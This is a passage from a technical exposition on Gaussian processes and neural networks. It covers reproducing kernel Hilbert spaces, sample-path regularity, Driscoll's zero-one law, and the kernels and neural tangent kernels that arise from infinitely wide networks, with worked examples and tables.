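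Under the squared exponential kernel, the process also has probability zero of drawing a function from the whole class that a fixed network architecture can represent. For example, a network with one input and 64 hidden units has 193 parameters. The values of $F$ at 194 different inputs have a Gaussian density on 194-dimensional space. The values that the network can produce at those inputs form a set of zero volume in that space, because they depend on only 193 parameters. The same argument works for any other fixed architecture.

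The RKHS (reproducing kernel Hilbert space), the sample paths and the support describe a Gaussian process exactly. Posterior means lie in the RKHS when the prior mean is zero. A set of functions describes the sample paths if it contains a draw from the process with probability one. A function $f$ belongs to the support if, for each $\varepsilon > 0$, a draw has a positive probability of staying within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ at all inputs.

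### Building the RKHS

In their monograph, Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, construct the space in two steps. The first step collects all finite weighted sums of kernel functions, $f = \sum_i a_i k(\cdot, x_i)$, where $k(\cdot,x_i)$ is the kernel with its second input held at $x_i$. The inner product of $f$ with another such sum $g = \sum_j b_j k(\cdot,y_j)$ is

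$$\langle f,g\rangle_k = \sum_i\sum_j a_i b_j\, k(x_i,y_j).$$

Taking $g = k(\cdot,x)$ gives $\langle f, k(\cdot,x)\rangle_k = \sum_i a_i k(x_i,x) = f(x)$. An inner product with a kernel function thus reproduces the value of $f$ at $x$, which is where the space gets its name. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$|f(x)-g(x)| \le \|f-g\|_k\,\sqrt{k(x,x)},$$

so two functions that are close in this norm are close at every input.

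The second step adds limits. When the mutual distances in the norm between the finite sums in a sequence shrink to zero, the inequality implies that their values at each input $x$ converge. These limiting values define a function. The RKHS consists of all finite sums and all such limits. Each kernel has exactly one RKHS.

The posterior mean from the two-point example, $-0.134\,e^{-x^2/2} + 1.892\,e^{-(x-1)^2/2}$, is a finite sum of this kind. Its squared norm is $0.134^2 + 1.892^2 - 2(0.134)(1.892)(0.607) = 3.29$, so its norm is 1.81. No function with this norm can exceed 1.81 in absolute value, and the posterior mean almost reaches that value at $x = 1$.

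The norm also measures roughness. For the squared exponential kernel on the whole line,

$$\|f\|_k^2 = C\int |\hat f(\omega)|^2\, e^{\ell^2\omega^2/2}\,d\omega,$$

where $\hat f(\omega)$ is the strength of the wave of frequency $\omega$ in $f$ and $C$ is a constant. With $\ell = 1$, a wave of frequency 2 costs about 7 times as much as a very slow wave of the same strength, and a wave of frequency 6 costs about 66 million times as much. Only very smooth functions have a finite norm.

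### Sample paths and the zero-one law

On a closed and bounded interval, a continuous kernel splits into a sum $k(x,x') = \sum_i h_i(x)h_i(x')$, where the functions $h_i$ are orthogonal in the $L^2$ sense and have norm one in the RKHS. A function belongs to the RKHS exactly when

$$f = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i \quad\text{with}\quad \|f\|_k^2 = \sum_i \alpha_i^2 < \infty.$$

A draw from the process has the same form, $F = \sum_i Z_i h_i$, but its coefficients $Z_i$ are independent standard Gaussians, which do not shrink as $i$ grows. Their squares average 1, so the sum of infinitely many of them is infinite.

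A continuous sample path $F$ lies outside the RKHS with probability one. Integrating the path against $h_i$ and dividing by $\int h_i^2$ recovers $Z_i$, so a path in the RKHS would need $\sum_i Z_i^2 < \infty$, which has probability zero. Textbooks often argue only that the first $m$ terms of the series for $F$ have an expected squared norm of $m$. Kanagawa and colleagues point out that this is not yet a proof, because the series converges in a weaker sense than the RKHS norm.

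Michael Driscoll asked in 1973 whether some other RKHS might contain the paths. Let $\mathcal H_r$ be the RKHS of a second kernel $r$, with norm $\|\cdot\|_r$. Driscoll's zero-one law gives

$$P(F\in\mathcal H_r) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathcal H_k\subset\mathcal H_r \text{ and } \sum_i \|h_i\|_r^2 < \infty,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Any given RKHS contains the draw with probability 0 or 1. When $r = k$, every term of the sum is 1, so the paths lie in the process's own RKHS only if that space has finite dimension. Emanuel Parzen stated this special case without proof, and Gopinath Kallianpur and Raoul LePage later proved it (Karvonen and Sørensen, 2026, *Gaussian Processes with Sample Paths in Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces*). Driscoll assumed continuous paths, and Lukić and Beder removed that assumption in 2001.

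Sample paths are rougher than the functions in the RKHS, and a posterior mean is smoother than the draws it averages. Märtens and Yau compared networks with posterior means, so the RKHS is the relevant set for their experiment.

### The support

Kallianpur also identified the support. For processes with continuous paths, it is the closure of the RKHS (Karvonen, 2021, *Small Sample Spaces for Gaussian Processes*). This closure consists of the continuous functions that RKHS functions can approximate to any accuracy, measured by the largest gap between their values. For many kernels, including the squared exponential, RKHS functions can approximate every continuous function on a closed and bounded region this way, so the support is the set of all continuous functions on that region.

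The support of such a process therefore contains every function that any ReLU, Softplus or tanh network can compute on that region. If "positive probability" refers to the support, the process covers the network's whole class, but if it refers to drawing a member of that class, the probability is zero. The phrase has to be defined before it can be used to compare a Gaussian process with a network.

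### Brownian motion and ReLU functions

The kernel $k(x,x') = \min(x,x')$ on $[0,1]$ is the covariance of Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk that starts at zero. The kernel's RKHS consists of the functions with $f(0) = 0$ that are integrals of a square-integrable slope $f'$, and the inner product is $\int_0^1 f'(t)g'(t)\,dt$. The function $\min(\cdot,x)$ has slope 1 up to $x$ and slope 0 afterwards, so its inner product with $f$ is $\int_0^x f'(t)\,dt = f(x)$, which is the reproducing property.

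A ReLU network with one input has a piecewise constant slope, so every such function with $f(0)=0$ lies in this RKHS, whatever the network's depth and width. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$ has squared norm $\tfrac12$. Each kernel function is a difference of two ReLUs, $\min(x,a) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-a)$ for $x \ge 0$ and $a \ge 0$. The posterior mean after $n$ measurements is a weighted sum of $n$ kernel functions, so a ReLU network with one hidden layer of $n+1$ units can compute it exactly, with kinks at the data points.

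The sample paths are much rougher. Over a step of length $h$, the path changes by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation $\sqrt h$, so its average slope has standard deviation $1/\sqrt h$, which is 10 for a step of 0.01 and 100 for a step of 0.0001. Paley, Wiener and Zygmund proved in 1933 that, with probability one, the path has no derivative at any point. Roughness can be measured more precisely by the exponents $\alpha$ for which changes over a step of length $h$ stay below a constant times $h^\alpha$. Karvonen notes that Brownian paths satisfy this bound for every $\alpha < \tfrac12$ and for no larger exponent.

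The support consists of all continuous functions on $[0,1]$ with $f(0) = 0$. It is larger than the RKHS, which excludes $\sqrt x$, for example, because its squared slope $1/(4x)$ has an infinite integral. Paths can still be very unlikely to stay close to a function in the support. A Brownian path stays within 0.5 of the zero function on the whole interval with probability 0.009, and within 0.1 with probability about $3\times10^{-54}$.

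Ratios of such probabilities are more informative. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the probability that the path stays within $\varepsilon$ of a function $g$, divided by the probability that it stays within $\varepsilon$ of zero, tends to $e^{-\|g\|_k^2/2}$ if $g$ lies in the RKHS and to zero if $g$ does not. The first limit follows from a formula that Cameron and Martin published in 1944. The limit is $e^{-1/4} \approx 0.78$ for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$ and zero for $\sqrt x$. This is the closest one can get to an exact version of the claim that one function is more probable than another under a Gaussian process, and the result holds for other kernels too.

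### The squared exponential kernel: corners and constants

With $\ell = 1$, the squared exponential kernel of one input has an explicit expansion:

$$e^{-(x-x')^2/2} = \sum_{n=0}^\infty h_n(x)h_n(x'),\qquad h_n(x) = e^{-x^2/2}\,\frac{x^n}{\sqrt{n!}}.$$

These $h_n$ are orthonormal in the RKHS, which is enough here, though they are not orthogonal in $L^2$. An RKHS function has the form $e^{-x^2/2}\sum_n \alpha_n x^n/\sqrt{n!}$ with $\sum_n\alpha_n^2 < \infty$, and a sample path has Gaussian coefficients $Z_n$ in place of the $\alpha_n$. Because $\sqrt{n!}$ grows so fast, both series converge for every $x$, so both kinds of function are analytic.

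The function $|x|$ has a corner at zero, so on $[-1,1]$ it is neither in the RKHS nor a possible sample path, but it is in the support.

On an interval, the RKHS does not even contain the nonzero constant functions. Steinwart and Christmann proved this in 2008, and Minh extended it to all nonzero polynomials in 2010, according to *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problems* (2021). The result holds because every RKHS function on an interval is the restriction of an RKHS function on the whole line. If the restriction equals a polynomial, the function on the line equals that polynomial everywhere, because both are analytic. But every RKHS function on the whole line is square-integrable, and no nonzero polynomial is.

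The expansion shows how narrowly constants miss. Writing the constant 1 in terms of the $h_n$ requires $\sum_n\alpha_n x^n/\sqrt{n!} = e^{x^2/2}$, which forces

$$\alpha_{2m}^2 = \frac{1}{4^m}\binom{2m}{m} = 1,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac38,\ \tfrac5{16},\ \tfrac{35}{128},\ \dots$$

and zero for odd $n$. These numbers shrink like $1/\sqrt{\pi m}$, too slowly for a finite sum. Yet the five terms listed already give a function that stays within 0.0002 of 1 on $[-1,1]$, and its squared norm is only 2.46. Corners are far more expensive. The waves that make up a corner weaken only like $1/\omega^2$, while the cost of a wave grows like $e^{\omega^2/2}$.

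The result for polynomials implies that the only affine function in the RKHS is zero. A ReLU network's function is affine on some interval, so it can lie in the RKHS only if it is zero. Softplus and tanh networks compute analytic functions, but their hidden units have singularities at complex inputs, while RKHS functions have none. With one hidden layer, these singularities cancel only when the network's function is affine, so again only the zero function lies in the RKHS. The posterior means of this Gaussian process therefore have only the zero function in common with the functions of these networks. This lack of overlap is weak evidence that two fitted curves will differ much, as it is when comparing ReLU networks with Softplus networks.

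Missing constants matter more when a function has several components. Suppose the interaction $f_{zc}(z,c)$ has the product kernel $e^{-(z-z')^2/2}\,e^{-(c-c')^2/2}$. If a function $g(z)$ of $z$ alone belonged to its RKHS, then fixing $z$ at a point where $g$ is not zero would leave a nonzero constant in the RKHS for $c$, which is impossible. So no main effect except zero belongs to the interaction's RKHS. In contrast, an interaction network can compute any main effect by setting the weights on the other input to zero, as Märtens and Yau note. In practice, though, the Gaussian process interaction can still imitate $g(z)$ on $[-1,1]$ to within 0.02 per cent, at a modest norm, by replacing the constant factor in $c$ with the five-term function above.

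Adding a constant to the kernel adds the missing constant functions to its RKHS. The sum $k(x,x') + 1$ is the kernel of the original process plus an independent random constant, and *Compressed Empirical Measures (in finite dimensions)* (2022) uses this construction. Other polynomials also have to be added separately. *Determinantal Point Processes Implicitly Regularize Semi-parametric Regression Problems* (2020) combines a set of polynomials with the squared exponential RKHS to fit a toy problem, the straight line $x+7$ plus one upward and one downward Gaussian bump. The polynomials and the RKHS share only the zero function, so neither part can exactly duplicate the other.

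The expansion also gives a concrete example of the zero-one law. Multiplying the squared exponential kernel by $1+xx'$ gives a kernel with expansion functions $\sqrt{n+1}\,h_n$, so the squared norm of $h_n$ in the new RKHS is $1/(n+1)$. These squared norms have an infinite sum, so the new space contains a sample path of the original process with probability zero. Multiplying by $1+3xx'+x^2x'^2$ instead gives squared norms $1/(n+1)^2$, which have a finite sum, so the probability is one. Karvonen proved that any set of probability one built from such rescaled spaces contains a strictly smaller one that also has probability one, so there is no unique smallest "set of sample paths".

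Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, argue against the squared exponential as a default choice because its analytic paths amount to assuming that a function's values near one point determine it everywhere. They placed noise-free measurements on a grid in the square $[1,2]^2$ and computed the posterior variance on $[-2,2]^2$, with length-scale 2. For the squared exponential kernel, the variance was essentially zero on $[0,1]^2$, where there were no data. Measurement noise reduces this effect, but the variance is still too small.

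They recommend the Matérn kernels instead, a family with a smoothness parameter called the order. With $r = |x-x'|$, the kernel of order $\tfrac12$ is $e^{-r/\ell}$, and the kernel of order $\tfrac32$ is $(1+\sqrt3\,r/\ell)\,e^{-\sqrt3\,r/\ell}$. Larger orders give smoother functions, and the squared exponential is the limit as the order goes to infinity. The cases compare as follows on the interval $[0,1]$.

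| Kernel | Functions in the RKHS | Sample paths | ReLU network functions in the RKHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(x,x')$ | square-integrable slope, $f(0)=0$ | continuous, nowhere differentiable | all with $f(0)=0$ |
| Matérn, order $\tfrac12$ | square-integrable slope | continuous, nowhere differentiable | all |
| Matérn, order $\tfrac32$ | square-integrable second derivative | differentiable once | affine functions only |
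| Squared exponential | analytic, no polynomial except zero | analytic | zero only |

The priors in the last three rows have the same support, the set of all continuous functions on the interval. Karvonen and Oates suggest orders $\tfrac32$ and $\tfrac52$ as defaults. For both orders, the RKHS contains constant functions but no functions with kinks.

### Networks with frozen hidden weights

If the RKHS has finite dimension, the distinctions between the RKHS, the paths and the support disappear. Suppose the kernel is degenerate, meaning that it is a finite sum $k(x,x') = \sum_{i=1}^m h_i(x)h_i(x')$. The RKHS is then the set of all linear combinations of $h_1,\dots,h_m$, every path is such a combination, and the support is the same linear space. For example, the straight-line kernel $1+xx'$ has $m=2$.

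A neural network gives a richer example. Fix the hidden weights and biases of a network with one hidden layer, and give the output weights and the output bias independent Gaussian distributions with variance $\tau^2$. The network's function is then a Gaussian process with kernel

$$k(x,x') = \tau^2 + \tau^2\sum_{j=1}^{H}\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x'+b_j).$$

With 64 hidden units, the space has at most 65 dimensions. Fixing the kinks at $0, \tfrac1{64},\dots,\tfrac{63}{64}$, as in the earlier ReLU approximation of $x^2$, gives exactly the piecewise linear functions on $[0,1]$ that bend only at multiples of $\tfrac1{64}$. The average of two such functions is another one, which is not generally true of the functions represented by trained networks of the same size.

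When training can also move the kinks, the same architecture has a functional dimension of 129 and can place a kink at $\tfrac1{128}$, which the frozen version cannot. Noise-free measurements at the 65 points $0,\tfrac1{64},\dots,1$ determine the frozen version's function completely, so its posterior variance is zero on the whole interval. This understates the uncertainty: if the true function bends at $\tfrac1{128}$, the frozen version's prediction there is wrong despite the zero variance. If a finite network's hidden weights are random too, its function is generally not a Gaussian process, but it approaches one, with its own kernel, as the width grows.

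### Sample paths in other spaces

The zero-one law applies to one candidate RKHS at a time, so it left open whether some processes have paths in no RKHS. Steinwart (2024), in *When does a Gaussian process have its paths in a reproducing kernel*, proved that Brownian motion is such a process. For a Matérn kernel of order $\alpha$ on a bounded region with $d$ inputs, some RKHS contains the paths exactly when $\alpha > d/2$. With three inputs, the order-$\tfrac32$ kernel narrowly misses this condition. The product of three one-dimensional order-$\tfrac32$ kernels does have paths in an RKHS, because the condition for products does not become stricter as inputs are added.

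Karvonen and Sørensen extended the zero-one law from Hilbert spaces to Banach spaces, which have a norm but need not have an inner product. As in an RKHS, functions in the Banach spaces they consider are close at every input if they are close in norm. The condition in the law becomes, roughly, that the random series $\sum_i Z_i h_i$ converges in the norm of the new space. The earlier condition, that the squared norms of the $h_i$ have a finite sum, is no longer enough in general.

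No RKHS contains the paths of Brownian motion, but a Banach space of this kind does. Zdzisław Brzeźniak showed that the paths lie in the fractional Sobolev spaces $W^{\alpha,p}(0,1)$ for $p > 2$ and $1/p < \alpha < \tfrac12$. Here $\alpha$ is the number of derivatives, which can be fractional, and $p$ is the power to which the norm raises them. When $p = 2$, the norm comes from an inner product, but no $\alpha$ satisfies these bounds.

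## Very wide networks and the kernels they produce

A network whose weights are all random approaches a Gaussian process as its hidden layers widen, and its architecture and activation function determine the kernel. Comparing a very wide network with a Gaussian process therefore means comparing two kernels.

### From random weights to a Gaussian process

Take a network with one hidden layer of $H$ units,

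$$f(x) = b_0 + \frac{1}{\sqrt H}\sum_{j=1}^{H} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x + b_j),$$

and draw all its weights and biases independently from Gaussian distributions with mean zero. Let the output weights $a_j$ have variance $\tau^2$ and the output bias $b_0$ have variance $\tau_0^2$. At a fixed input, the $H$ terms of the sum are independent, share one distribution and have mean zero. If their variance is finite, the central limit theorem makes the sum, divided by $\sqrt H$, Gaussian as $H$ grows. The multivariate version of the theorem covers any finite list of inputs at once, which is exactly what the definition of a Gaussian process requires. The covariance is

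$$k(x,x') = \tau_0^2 + \tau^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(w\cdot x+b)\,\sigma(w\cdot x'+b)\big],$$

where the expectation runs over the weights and bias of one hidden unit. Radford Neal derived this limit in the mid-1990s.

The kernel of the network with frozen hidden weights is the average of $\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x'+b_j)$ over the $H$ units, which converges to the expectation above by the law of large numbers. For ReLU, scaled so that the expected variance at an input is 1, the average has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5/H}$. That is 0.28 for the 64 units that Märtens and Yau used and 0.07 for 1,000 units. At 64 units, two random draws of the hidden layer can have visibly different kernels.

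### The ReLU kernel and its recursion in depth

For ReLU the expectation has a closed form, which Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul published in 2009. Treat the bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so that $x$ becomes the vector $\tilde x = (x,1)$, and let $\theta$ be the angle between $\tilde x$ and $\tilde x'$. With standard Gaussian hidden weights, $\tau^2 = 2$ and no output bias,

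$$k(x,x') = \frac1\pi\Big(\tilde x\cdot\tilde x'\,(\pi-\theta) + |\tilde x|\,|\tilde x'|\sin\theta\Big).$$

For vectors of length 1 with dot product $u = \cos\theta$, this becomes the arc-cosine function

$$\kappa_1(u) = \frac1\pi\Big(u\,(\pi-\arccos u) + \sqrt{1-u^2}\Big).$$

The same argument applies to a second hidden layer. Given the outputs of the first layer, the units of the second have independent Gaussian inputs, whose covariance is an average over the first layer's units. As the first layer widens, this average approaches a fixed value. Bietti and Bach (2020) explain in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* that the deep kernel on the unit sphere is $\kappa_1$ applied once per hidden layer.

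Two orthogonal inputs of length 1 have $u = 0$. The first hidden layer raises their correlation to $\kappa_1(0) = 1/\pi = 0.318$. For the second layer, $\arccos 0.318 = 1.247$, so

$$\kappa_1(0.318) = \frac{0.318\times 1.895 + 0.948}{\pi} = 0.494.$$

The correlation is 0.605 after the third layer and 0.681 after the fourth, and it exceeds 0.99 after 100 layers. A very deep random ReLU network of this kind is therefore nearly constant on the unit sphere. For other activations, each layer also replaces the covariance of two inputs with $\tau_0^2 + \tau^2\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)\sigma(v)]$, where $u$ and $v$ are Gaussian with the covariances of the layer below.

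### Which architectures have this limit

The layer-by-layer argument fails when layers share weights. A recurrent network applies the same matrix at every step, so conditioning on the outputs of one step changes the distribution of the matrix at the next. Yang (2019), in *Tensor Programs I*, solved this by defining a small programming language for network computations and proving that every program in it has a Gaussian process limit. The language covers fully connected, recurrent, convolutional and graph networks, as well as pooling, skip connections, attention, batch normalisation and layer normalisation.

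The theorem assumes Gaussian weights whose variance shrinks in proportion to one over the width, and output weights that are independent of everything else and appear nowhere else in the network. The activation can grow roughly as fast as $e^{|t|^{2-\varepsilon}}$ and can be discontinuous. Attention and layer normalisation need an extra regularity condition. Convergence holds at any finite set of inputs. For whole random functions to converge, the networks' functions must also not oscillate more and more wildly between those inputs as the width grows, which the theorem does not establish.

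Yang also measured how fast the kernel of a finite network approaches the limit, using 100 random networks at each width from 32 to 8,192. For a recurrent network, a transformer and two other architectures, the error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the width, the same rate as in the ReLU calculation above.

### The neural tangent kernel

The kernel $k$ describes a network before it has seen any data. Training by gradient descent involves a different kernel. For the squared error $\tfrac12\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$ and very small steps, the network's output at an input $x$ changes at the rate

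$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i \Theta(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big),\qquad \Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

The function $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. It is large when the same parameters influence the outputs at both inputs, so correcting the error at one input also changes the output at the other.

In a finite network, $\Theta$ depends on the current weights and so changes during training. *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning* (2024) states that $\Theta$ converges to a fixed kernel as the hidden layers widen. This kernel stays the same throughout training. With the factor $1/\sqrt H$ in front of the sum, each hidden weight has a gradient of order $1/\sqrt H$ and barely moves, but together these small movements change the output by an amount of order 1. The network then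 behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights.

For one hidden layer, the limit is

$$\Theta(x,x') = k(x,x') + \tau^2\,(\tilde x\cdot\tilde x')\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma'(w\cdot x+b)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x'+b)\big],$$

again without an output bias. The output weights contribute the first term and the hidden weights the second, so training only the output weights leaves just the random-network kernel. For ReLU, $\sigma'$ is 1 when a unit is on and 0 when it is off. The expectation is then the probability that a unit is on at both inputs, $(\pi-\theta)/(2\pi)$. For two orthogonal unit vectors the second term vanishes, and their correlation under the tangent kernel is $0.318/2 = 0.159$. With two hidden layers it is 0.229, less than half the 0.494 of the random-network kernel.

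The two kernels are also used in different procedures. Conditioning the random-network Gaussian process on data gives the Bayesian posterior of an infinitely wide network. Training many such networks to convergence and averaging them gives kernel regression with the tangent kernel, as *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Simon, Anand and DeWeese, 2021) notes. The table shows the results of both procedures for the earlier example, with measurements of 1 at $x=0$ and 2 at $x=1$. The two posterior means assume a noise variance of 0.1, and the predictions in the tangent-kernel column fit both points exactly.

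| $x$ | Squared exponential, posterior mean | Random ReLU network, posterior mean | ReLU tangent kernel, average trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 3.87 | 3.63 |

At $x=3$ both ReLU kernels give predictions close to 4, the value of the finite network function $1+\max(0,x)$. Far from the origin these kernels grow in proportion to $|x|$, so their predictions continue roughly along a straight line. All three columns are Gaussian process or kernel predictions, so the large disagreement between "a network" and "a Gaussian process" in this example comes from the choice of kernel.

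### How the activation sets the smoothness

With one input, the slope of a random ReLU network jumps at every kink by a small random amount of order $1/\sqrt H$. As the number of kinks grows, the slope becomes a random walk with smaller and smaller steps, and in the limit it behaves like Brownian motion. The limiting function therefore has a continuous first derivative but no second derivative, like a draw from the Matérn process of order $\tfrac32$.

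The same is true of the kernels near $\theta = 0$. The expansion of $\kappa_1$ begins $1-\theta^2/2+|\theta|^3/(3\pi)$, and the Matérn kernel of order $\tfrac32$ also has a cubic term in the distance. The tangent kernel contains $1-|\theta|/\pi$, which has a corner at zero like that of the Laplace kernel $e^{-r/\ell}$, which is the Matérn kernel of order $\tfrac12$. Bietti and Bach proved that the lowest-order non-smooth term determines how quickly the kernel suppresses high frequencies, and therefore which functions the RKHS contains. On the unit sphere, ReLU tangent kernels and the Laplace kernel have the same RKHS, a result Chen and Xu proved independently at about the same time.

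Two kernels with the same RKHS can still assign different norms to the same function, and so make different predictions. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, Lencevičius (2022) tried to match the Laplace and tangent kernels in practice and found that the tangent kernel's bias parameter mattered for the match. Away from the sphere, the Laplace kernel decays with distance while the tangent kernel grows.

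*Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2026) extends the analysis from ReLU to most common activations. The smoothness $s$ of an activation is the order of its lowest derivative that jumps at zero, so ReLU has $s=1$. The order of a Sobolev space is the number of square-integrable derivatives its functions have. For inputs on a $d$-dimensional sphere and networks with random biases, the RKHS is the Sobolev space of order $d/2+s+\tfrac12$ for the random network and $d/2+s-\tfrac12$ for the tangent kernel. On a circle, where $d=1$, these orders are $s+1$ and $s$.

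| Activation | $s$ | Random network | Tangent kernel | Effect of more layers on the space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step function | 0 | 1 with one hidden layer | undefined | grows |
| ReLU, LeakyReLU, SELU | 1 | 2 | 1 | none |
| CELU | 2 | 3 | 2 | none |
| Softplus, tanh, GELU | $\infty$ | inside every Sobolev space | inside every Sobolev space | not known |
| Polynomial of degree $m$ | $\infty$ | polynomials up to degree $m$ with one hidden layer | the same | degree rises to $m^L$ with $L$ hidden layers |

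The result also holds beyond spheres. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that on a bounded region of $p$-dimensional space, the RKHS of the tangent kernel is the Sobolev space of order $(p+1)/2$, the same order that $s=1$ gives.

A ReLU kink has square-integrable derivatives only up to orders below $\tfrac32$. With one input, the tangent kernel's RKHS has order 1 and contains every ReLU network function, but the random-network kernel's RKHS has order 2 and contains only the affine ones. With two or more inputs, both orders are at least $\tfrac32$, so a ReLU network function with a crease lies outside both spaces. No finite ReLU network therefore computes the posterior means of the infinite-width limit, except affine ones. A function in the limiting RKHS spreads its output weight over infinitely many units, whereas a single unit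 concentrates it at one point.

Holzmüller and Schölpple also proved that, for $d = 1$ or 2, the sample paths of the ReLU limit have every Sobolev order below $\tfrac32$ and none above. They conjectured that finite random networks are rougher, with order at most 1 for ReLU, which would make the limit half an order smoother. For ReLU this cannot be right on the Sobolev scale, because a function with a kink already has every order below $\tfrac32$. The limit does gain half an order if one measures roughness by the largest change over a short step, much as a random walk has jumps but its limit, Brownian motion, has none.

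The RKHS of a two-input random ReLU network contains constants and smooth main effects, so a very wide network fitted as an interaction can absorb them exactly. The RKHS of a product of squared exponential kernels contains neither.

### What depth changes in the limit

A short calculation shows why depth has no effect on the space for ReLU. Near $u=1$, $\kappa_1(1-t) = 1-t+c\,t^{3/2}+\dots$ with $c = 0.30$. Applying $\kappa_1$ twice gives $1-t+2c\,t^{3/2}+\dots$, so the coefficient doubles and the exponent stays the same. For the step function, the corresponding expansion is $1-c'\sqrt t$. Applying that kernel function twice turns the square root into a fourth root, which makes the kernel sharper and the space larger. On a circle, adding a second hidden layer lowers the Sobolev order from 1 to $\tfrac34$.

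If a ReLU network has one hidden layer and no biases, the odd part of its function is linear, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-t) = t$. The infinite-width limit has the same restriction. Adding a second hidden layer removes it. A tanh network without biases computes only odd functions, whatever its depth.

Bietti and Bach tested the prediction by fitting exact kernel regression to 50,000 images of handwritten digits. Accuracy was between 98.46 and 98.53 per cent for the tangent kernels of networks with one to four hidden layers, between 98.60 and 98.67 per cent for the random-network kernels, and 98.39 per cent for the Laplace kernel.

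*A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) proves that on the circle, a ReLU tangent kernel with $D$ layers has the Sobolev space of order 1 as its RKHS at every depth, with the norm shrinking only by a factor of about $D$. Applying the tent function ten times produces a sawtooth with a slope of 1,024 in absolute value, so its norm is about 1,024 before dividing by this factor and about 93 after. For twenty applications, the norms are about a million and 50,000. But a finite network needs only two more units for each further application.

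For Softplus and tanh, which Märtens and Yau's question also concerns, Holzmüller and Schölpple leave open whether the space changes beyond one hidden layer.

### Choosing an activation to obtain a given kernel

The limit also works in reverse: one can start from a kernel and look for a network that produces it. Simon and colleagues solved this for networks with one hidden layer and inputs of equal length. Suppose the desired kernel depends only on the correlation $c$ of the inputs and has the form $K(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k c^k$ with $\alpha_k\ge 0$. Let $h_k$ be the Hermite polynomials, scaled to have variance 1 under a standard Gaussian. For two standard Gaussians $z_1,z_2$ with correlation $c$, $\mathbb{E}[h_k(z_1)h_k(z_2)] = c^k$, and products of different Hermite polynomials average to zero. The activation

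$$\sigma(t) = \sum_k \pm\sqrt{\alpha_k}\;h_k(t)$$

therefore gives the kernel $K$ for the random network, whatever the signs. Replacing $\alpha_k$ by $\alpha_k/(k+1)$ gives $K$ as the tangent kernel.

For example, the squared exponential kernel with length-scale 1 equals $e^{c-1}$ for inputs of length 1, so $\alpha_k = e^{-1}/k!$. The series sums to $\sigma(t) = e^{t-1}$ if all signs are positive, and to $\sigma(t) = \cos t + \sin t$ if the signs repeat the pattern $+,+,-,-$. On the unit sphere, an infinitely wide random network with either activation is the squared exponential Gaussian process.

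Away from the sphere the two activations part company. If the hidden weights are standard Gaussian, the trigonometric identities give

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\cos w\cdot x+\sin w\cdot x)(\cos w\cdot x'+\sin w\cdot x')\big] = e^{-|x-x'|^2/2}$$

for all inputs, so the periodic activation reproduces the kernel everywhere. The exponential activation gives $e^{|x+x'|^2/2-2}$, which explodes as the inputs grow.

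Simon and colleagues found in experiments that polynomial activations generally made the training of finite networks diverge. To imitate the tangent kernel of a ReLU network with four hidden layers, they instead tuned an activation that combined one ReLU, one cosine and a straight line. A network with one hidden layer of 4,096 units using this activation closely followed the deep network's training and test errors on a wine-quality data set of 800 training examples.

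For kernels without a convenient formula, one can learn the activation. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2024), in *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes*, represent the activation by a tiny network and adjust it together with the weight variances. They compare the outputs of the random network with those of the target Gaussian process at randomly chosen inputs, using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which has an explicit formula for Gaussian distributions. For a Matérn kernel of order $\tfrac52$, learning the activation alone did not give a good match, but learning the variances as well did.

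The activation is not unique, since $\sigma(t)$, $-\sigma(t)$ and $\sigma(-t)$ all give the same kernel. The match also holds only over the range used for training. An activation fitted on $[-3,3]$ drifted from the target outside that range, while a learned sum of sines and cosines did not, consistent with the exact calculation for $\cos t+\sin t$. Someone who wants a network and a Gaussian process to share a prior, so that any remaining disagreement has another cause, can therefore get quite close with a single wide hidden layer.

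### What a fixed kernel gives up

None of the limiting kernels depends on the measurements $y$. The ReLU kernel depends only on the lengths of the input vectors and the angle between them, so it favours no direction. If the true function depends on only the first of ten inputs, a finite network can turn its hidden weights towards that input during training. In the tangent-kernel limit the hidden weights hardly move, so the kinks stay where they were randomly placed, and training only adjusts how much each one contributes. This is usually called lazy training (Bietti and Bach). Even an ordinary Gaussian process with a separate length-scale for each input adapts more, because fitting the length-scales changes its kernel.

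The loss comes from dividing the sum over hidden units by $\sqrt H$. If one divides by $H$ instead and trains with correspondingly larger steps, the amount the hidden weights move does not shrink as the network gets wider. In this mean-field limit, a fixed kernel no longer describes training.

Simon and colleagues saw the difference when they trained networks on parity, the task of telling whether the number of ones among 11 bits is odd, using half of the 2,048 possible inputs. The activations $10\sin(6t)$ and $\tfrac12\sin(6t)$ have tangent kernels that differ only by a factor of 400. This factor cancels in kernel regression, so the theory gives the same average prediction for both. The network with the first activation got 82 per cent of the unseen inputs right, and the network with the second got 100 per cent. The researchers had expected at most 75 per cent from a kernel of this kind,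 and they concluded that an explanation would need ideas from outside the kernel regime.

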